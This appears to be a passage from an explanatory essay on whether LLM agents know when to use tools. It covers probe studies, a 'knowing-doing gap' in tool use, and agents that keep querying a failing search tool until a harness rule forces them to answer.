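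A probe is a compromise because it is separate from the model but reads the model's own activity. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), probes predicted whether a model would fail a task without tools, with AUROCs from 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. The probe in *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) was less successful with GPT-OSS, missing 267 of the 1,027 steps that required a tool and giving a false alarm on 225 of the 966 that did not. Wu, Lee and colleagues also trained small programs on models' internal activity. These were generally better than the model's own report at predicting whether the model needed help, but similar programs could not reliably predict whether a search would improve the answer.

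Asking the model directly can give a misleading impression of self-knowledge. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) checked whether models used a tool when they had said they needed one. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B was perfectly consistent because it answered "no" every time it was asked whether it needed a tool, and never used one.

A model can also judge correctly and still not act on its judgement. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool and questions that required two facts. The tool sometimes failed, returning a paragraph meant for a different question. The agents called the results of a failing tool useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them kept searching until they ran out of steps. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. It stopped on its own to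 answer only one of these, although it got 114 right when the researchers made it answer at that point.

Telling the smaller models how many steps they had did not solve the problem, as they mostly waited until the last step to answer. Doubling the number of steps roughly doubled their searches on a failing tool without making them more successful.

The researchers then had the surrounding software apply a rule: once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, it could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across conditions in which the tool worked, failed or recovered rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Every model did better with the rule when the tool was failing, although for some models stating the number of steps worked at least as well.

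In this arrangement, the model judges each result and the software decides what to do about it. Neither side of the argument quite describes this division. Yona and colleagues are right that the software needs a signal, but the model did not have to be in control. The rule still depends on the quality of the model's judgements. Paragraphs about unrelated subjects are easy to recognise as useless, but an agent that accepted a plausible but false page would never trigger the rule.
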